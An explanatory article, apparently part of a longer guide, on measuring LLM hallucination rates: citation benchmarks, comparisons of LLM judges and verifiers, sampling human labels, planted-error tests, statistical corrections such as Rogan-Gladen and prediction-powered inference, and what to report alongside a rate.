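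The benchmark contains 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, chosen to be hard. A second LLM asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, the judge extracts claims with their citations, searches for each source in up to five rounds, and selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It then checks whether the reference exists and is described correctly, and whether its content supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test. For example, one model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

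Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling some 120 claims from ten responses. The judge matched their agreed labels on whether the content supported the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge's lead over SAFE amounts to only about seven claims. The judge can also miss support outside the 1,500 words it receives, which would make a model look worse than it is.

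These are the failure rates on questions about research papers for two leading models of late 2025:

| Model | Web search | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented references, but the cited source still often failed to support the claim. Checking only that the linked pages exist would have missed most of these failures. Averaged over all four subjects, the hallucination rate with search was 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2. Ordinary questions would presumably produce lower rates.

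Claude also cited more encyclopaedia articles, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap in content failures. If so, a model can improve its score by citing simpler sources, even where a specialist would prefer the original paper.

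## Testing a metric and reporting a rate

A benchmark score measures how well a metric performed on other people's texts. A hospital that wants to report a hallucination rate for its own patient summaries needs to know how many errors the metric misses in those summaries and how many correct statements it flags. An evaluator labels a sample of the summaries, measures both rates and tests the metric on planted errors, then corrects the flagged rate and reports it with a margin of error.

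### Similar accuracy, different verdicts

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested whether a good benchmark score makes this work unnecessary. They ran five evaluators on LLM-AggreFact: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck-type verifiers, including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, which gave them 14 datasets.

GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The result was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. Two developers who checked the same system with different evaluators could therefore get quite different lists of its errors.

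Two evaluators can also have about the same balanced accuracy when one misses more unsupported claims and the other wrongly flags more supported ones. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo caught 53% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 32% of supported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B caught 67% and wrongly flagged 47%. Each evaluator's rates changed from one dataset to the next. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B caught 31% of unsupported texts in AggreFact-CNN and 91% in FactCheck-GPT, a set of ChatGPT answers.

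These differences carry over to the error rates that the evaluators report. The table shows results for one model's summaries of media interviews.

| Evaluator | Balanced accuracy on this dataset | Claims flagged | Summaries with a flagged claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 72.1% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
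| MiniCheck-FT5 | 68.4% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa are equally accurate here, but GPT-4 Turbo reports a third of the true rate of unsupported claims, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa reports well over one and a half times the true rate. On RAGTruth's question-answering data, GPT-4 Turbo instead overestimated the rate, flagging 21% of Llama-2-70B's claims when the human labels put the rate at 3.6%. Part of that gap may come from the labels. In LLM-AggreFact's version of this data, 11% of Llama-2-7B's answers contain an unsupported claim, whereas RAGTruth's own annotators found unsupported claims in 52%, so LLM-AggreFact seems to have dropped or reclassified many of the original annotations.

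Eight of the datasets had at least six systems to compare. An evaluator misjudged a pair of systems if it found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they did show. On average across these datasets, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%, but neither ever reversed the direction of a significant difference. On the media interviews, the human labels showed no significant difference between any two of the six models, but GPT-4 Turbo reported one for 5 of the 15 pairs.

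All five evaluators were biased toward copied wording. Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the share of each claim's word pairs that also occur in the source. Among the claims with the highest overlap in summaries and long answers, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported ones. They also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when overlap was low. A system that paraphrases freely will therefore look less faithful than it is.

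The evaluators date from 2024, and the best judges have improved since then. Errors in the human labels also make the evaluators look somewhat worse than they were. But the main problem remains that a metric's rates change with the data. In Hobbs and Hinson's 2026 test, one decision model's catch rate was about twice as high on RAGTruth as on AggreFact-CNN.

### Three judges, one ranking

A newer study gives more encouraging evidence about rankings. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, from short chats to film scripts. One LLM, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the summaries into claims and checked each claim against the conversation. The researchers repeated the check on 8,400 of the summaries with two other judges, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2. All three judges ranked the models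 similarly, and three runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 gave nearly identical rankings. None of the judges was among the 28 models. Their balanced accuracy on 2,625 human-labelled claims ranged from 80.5% to 87.1%.

Judges can agree on a ranking and still report the wrong rates. Suppose one judge catches 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 8% of supported ones, while another catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%. They would report these rates for three systems:

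| System | True rate | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Y | 5% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Z | 10% | 14.2% | 10.8% |

Both rankings are correct, but the first judge's rate for X is more than four times the true rate. Judges that share a bias, such as a tendency to mark paraphrases as unfaithful, can also produce the same wrong ranking.

DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 3.6% of GPT-5's claims unsupported, the lowest rate of any model in Zhou and colleagues' results. The judge's balanced accuracy of 87.1% implies that its catch rate is 74 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate, but it doesn't determine either rate. Even before allowing for sampling error, GPT-5's true rate of unsupported claims could be anywhere from zero, if all the flagged claims are false alarms, to about 4.9%, if the judge never raises false alarms. Seventeen of the 28 models scored between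 95.0% and 96.4% on faithfulness, so a strong correlation across all 28 is weak evidence about the order within that group.

### Labelling a sample

The labelled claims should come from the texts the evaluator wants to report on, with some from every system being compared. Errors in those texts may be rare, which makes the catch rate hard to measure. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten unsupported claims. If the metric catches seven of the ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%.

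It is tempting to label only the claims that the metric flagged, since most of the errors should be among them, but such a sample contains none of the errors that the metric missed. A better way is to sample flagged and passed claims separately and then scale each sample up to the size of its group. In this invented example, a metric has checked 2,000 claims:

| Metric's verdict | Claims | Labelled by people | Found unsupported | Estimate for the whole group |
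|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 100 | 38 | 91 |
| Passed | 1,760 | 300 | 6 | 35 |

About 126 of the 2,000 claims are therefore unsupported, or 6.3%. The metric caught 91 of these (72%) and wrongly flagged 149 of the other 1,874 (8%). Without scaling up from the sample, it would seem to have caught 38 of 44, or 86%. If errors are independent, the margin of error on the 6.3% is about 1.8 points either way, compared with about 2.4 points for 400 claims chosen at random from all 2,000. The catch rate is less certain because it depends on only six errors that the metric missed. If people had found three such errors, the catch rate would be 84%, and if they had found nine, it would be 63%.

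The evaluator should calculate both rates separately for each system and, where there are enough examples, for each type of error. Godbole and Jia also recommend sampling claims with different amounts of copied wording, and claims whose evidence is spread across a long source. They ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the same sources, both whole and split into chunks of about 500 words. On Wice, a set of Wikipedia sentences with long cited sources, the model passed 84% of supported claims when the sources were whole and 63% when they were split. An evaluator who sampled only short sources would miss this problem.

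### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, the evaluator takes a text known to be faithful, changes a fact and checks whether the metric detects the error. In the bridge example, "Tuesday" could become "Friday". Nobody has to label the result, because the evaluator already knows what is wrong and where. This makes it easy to collect many examples of an error that seldom occurs naturally.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* describes two early tests of this kind. *GO FIGURE* (2021) used software to add errors to reference summaries by swapping names and pronouns, negating verbs and replacing adjectives with their opposites. A metric's score should fall as the number of errors rises. Of the ten metrics tested, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L often failed this requirement and sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

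*BUMP* (2023) contains 889 pairs, each made up of a CNN/DailyMail reference summary and a copy to which a person added one error of a known type. People added the errors because those made by models had turned out to be systematically different. Since the two texts are otherwise the same, each pair shows whether a metric scores the copy with the error lower. The metrics that best separated faithful from unfaithful summaries overall were not always the most reliable on pairs.

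*Can We Trust the Judges?*, published in 2026, reports experiments from 2025 that test whether a metric can tell bad answers from worse ones. The researchers took 100 questions asked by Google users, each with a correct answer. An LLM paraphrased each answer and then added errors in four steps, which gave five versions of each. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July to August 1776 and then to 1781, and in the last version the declaration frees the colonies from Spanish rule.

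Six open models judged each answer directly by comparing it with the correct one. RAGAS's factual correctness metric splits the answer and the correct answer into claims, then compares the claims. RAGAS's separate faithfulness score checks claims against retrieved passages. A variant of the factual correctness metric used an open LLM to split the answers and an NLI model to compare the claims. Scores should fall as errors accumulate, so the best possible Kendall's tau is −1.

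| Method | Model | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS factual correctness | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting with an NLI model | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.94 |
| Direct judge | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.86 |
| Direct judge | Five smaller open models | −0.70 to −0.81 |

The two results for Llama-3.3-70B are the most informative because they suggest that splitting the text into claims helped regardless of which model was used. But the errors accumulated a few facts at a time, so a score that counts wrong facts should fall at each step almost by design. The strict rule instead requires noticing the first error. None of the direct judges was a leading model of 2026 or a model that reasons at length before answering.

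Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. In the example about independence, the first wrong version dates the Declaration's adoption to 5 August but still puts Congress's vote "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could notice this contradiction without looking at the correct answer. The artificial errors used to train FactCC had a similar fault.

A planted-error test also can't measure the overall catch rate on a system's real errors, because that rate depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a metric catches 95% of wrong numbers and 40% of dropped qualifications, such as a missing "may". On a planted set with equal numbers of each, it catches 67.5% of the errors. If four fifths of a system's real errors are dropped qualifications and the rest are wrong numbers, it catches only 51%. The test set should also include harmless rewrites, since otherwise a metric that flags every edited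 text would get a perfect score. It should include filler sentences too, like those that raised MiniCheck's scores.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The share of claims that a metric flags includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If *C* is the catch rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *t* the true rate of unsupported claims, then:

flagged rate = *C* × *t* + *F* × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

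true rate = (flagged rate − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

Suppose *C* is 0.70 and *F* is 0.08, and the metric flags 12% of system A's claims and 10% of system B's:

A: (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.70 − 0.08) = 0.04 / 0.62 ≈ 6.5%

B: (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.70 − 0.08) = 0.02 / 0.62 ≈ 3.2%

A's flagged rate is only slightly higher than B's, but A makes twice as many errors. With these values of *C* and *F*, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below about 21% and too low when it is above that. This helps explain why Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B overestimated error rates on RAGTruth, where few claims were unsupported, and underestimated them on Reveal, where at least two thirds were.

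Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a margin of error. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*ₛ + *t*² *C*(1 − *C*)/*m*ᵤ] / (*C* − *F*)²

where *f* is the flagged rate among *n* claims, and people have labelled *m*ₛ supported and *m*ᵤ unsupported claims to measure *F* and *C*. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

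The margin can be large. If system A's 12% comes from 2,000 claims, and *F* and *C* come from 300 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the corrected rate is 6.5% with a margin of about 5 points either way. Most of the margin comes from uncertainty in the false alarm rate. When errors are rare, nearly all claims are supported, so a small mistake in *F* affects nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten claims of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. With their formula, the 400 labels here would go to roughly 316 supported and 84 unsupported claims.

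A margin of 5 points is wider than the evaluator could get by ignoring the metric and labelling 400 random claims. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels alone. If the true error rate is 5% and the judge is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, the judge has to be right about 96% of the time, even with an unlimited number of texts to judge. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges met the condition for beating human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. A team that measures a fairly faithful system only once is therefore usually better off labelling that system's claims directly. The correction becomes worthwhile when a team measures *C* and *F* once and uses them for many later batches.

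### When the correction fails

Reusing *C* and *F* is also the riskiest part of the method, because a different system may produce claims that are easier or harder to check. If the metric's false alarm rate is 10% on system A instead of 8%, A's corrected rate falls from 6.5% to 3.3%, and the difference between A and B disappears.

On RAGTruth, Godbole and Jia measured Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rates on one system's output, used them to correct the estimates for the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. They also tried choosing a new threshold on the same system's output, either to make the flagged rate match the human one or to maximise balanced accuracy. The table shows how far the resulting error rates were from the human ones, in percentage points.

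| RAGTruth data | No correction | Correction formula | Threshold set to match the human rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four datasets. Much of the damage came from systems with too few errors to measure a catch rate. When the rates for CNN/DailyMail were measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had unsupported content in only 0.8% of its claims, the corrected estimates were off by 66 points on average. When they were measured on Llama-2-13B, which had unsupported content in 9.6%, the correction cut the average error from 3.5 to 1.8 points. A matched threshold worked better throughout, but it requires a metric that gives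 a score. It also relies on false alarms and missed errors cancelling out, which may not happen for a system with a very different error rate.

A judge's errors can reverse a comparison between two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the judge Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same catch and false alarm rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, where its catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by only 9 points, compared with 38 for Qwen's. The same arithmetic applies to summaries.

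The difference *C* − *F* also determines how sensitive the corrected rate is to error. When it is 0.62, a one-point error in the flagged rate changes the corrected rate by 1.6 points. When it is 0.09, the same error changes it by 11 points, and the evaluator needs a better metric or more human labels. A flagged rate below *F* gives a negative corrected rate. With the rates used above, a system with 7% of its claims flagged would have a corrected rate of −1.6%. The system may make very few errors, or *F* may have been measured on unsuitable texts.

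### Combining labels with predictions

Prediction-powered inference, the method that ARES uses, does not need separate catch and false alarm rates. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a combination of a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In its simplest form:

estimate = judge's rate on all texts + (human rate − judge's rate, both on the labelled sample)

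Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 claims as unsupported. People label a random sample of 500 and find 7% unsupported, while the judge flags 13% of the same sample. The judge's rate is 6 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 claims is 12 − 6 = 6%. The human labels alone would give 7%. The corrected estimate is lower because it accounts for the judge flagging a slightly larger share of the sample than of the whole collection.

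A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge only as much influence as it deserves:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all texts − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For a judge with the catch and false alarm rates used above, the best λ is about a third, so the estimate becomes 6.7%. The gain is modest when errors are rare. In this example, the judge's verdicts on 10,000 claims improve the estimate about as much as 130 extra human labels would. But a poor judge does less harm here than in the correction formula, because λ shrinks towards zero.

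In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the only method that showed Gemma clearly ahead, though it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. The two models were practically tied on mathematics questions, and the same method correctly showed no clear difference, while the raw verdicts and the shared correction both showed Gemma behind.

The labelled sample has to represent the texts in the report. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased when the true error rate in the labelled sample differed from the rate in the texts under evaluation. Their own correction stayed unbiased as long as the judge's catch and false alarm rates stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a team with a fresh random sample from each system. A team with only old labels has to rely on the correction and the riskier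 assumption that the judge's rates haven't changed. The standard margins of error also assume that evaluators don't use earlier results to choose which texts to label next, though newer versions of the method allow this.

### What to publish with the rate

A reader can't interpret a hallucination rate without knowing how it was measured. Anyone reporting a rate should give the judge's exact version, the full prompt and any threshold. They should also state the unit, such as claims or whole summaries, since the interview summaries in Godbole and Jia's test had an error rate of 19% by claim and 49% by summary.

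Fiedler recommends stating whether the rate is raw or corrected, which method corrected it, and whether the compared models shared one set of labels. The report should also include the catch and false alarm rates, each with its own margin of error. If these rates are poor or differ between the models, evaluators should make a weaker claim instead of switching to whichever method gives the most favourable result.

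The margin of error should account for sampling error in both the labelled sample and the texts that the metric checked. Errors often cluster in the same answer, so treating claims as independent makes the margin too small. One remedy is the bootstrap, in which a program draws whole answers at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and then recalculates the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval. The program should redraw the labelled answers in the same way. If two systems answered the same questions, it should draw questions instead of answers and keep both systems' answers to each question together.

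A report of a faithfulness rate should also include a measure of completeness, because a system that copied one sentence from every source would score perfectly on faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of each conversation's key facts that the summaries included. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were almost equally faithful, at 96.1% and 96.4%, but GPT-4o-mini's summaries contained 49.7% of the key facts and GPT-5's contained 81.7%.

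Refusals can hide failures in a similar way. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions and 4 of its answers are unfaithful, its error rate is 5% of answers, but it failed to give a faithful answer to 24% of the questions. Publishing the counts lets readers calculate either figure. For the 2,000 claims in the earlier example, a short report could read:

> The assistant declined 30 of 430 questions. Its other 400 answers contained 2,000 claims. The judge, whose version and prompt appear in the appendix, flagged 240 of them (12%) as unsupported. People labelled 100 flagged and 300 passed claims. We estimate from these labels that 6.3% of all claims lack support in the retrieved passages (95% interval 4.5% to 8.1%, treating claims as independent). We count a true claim as unsupported if the passages don't support it. The judge catches about 72% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 8% of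 supported ones. The answers included 71% of the facts on our checklist.
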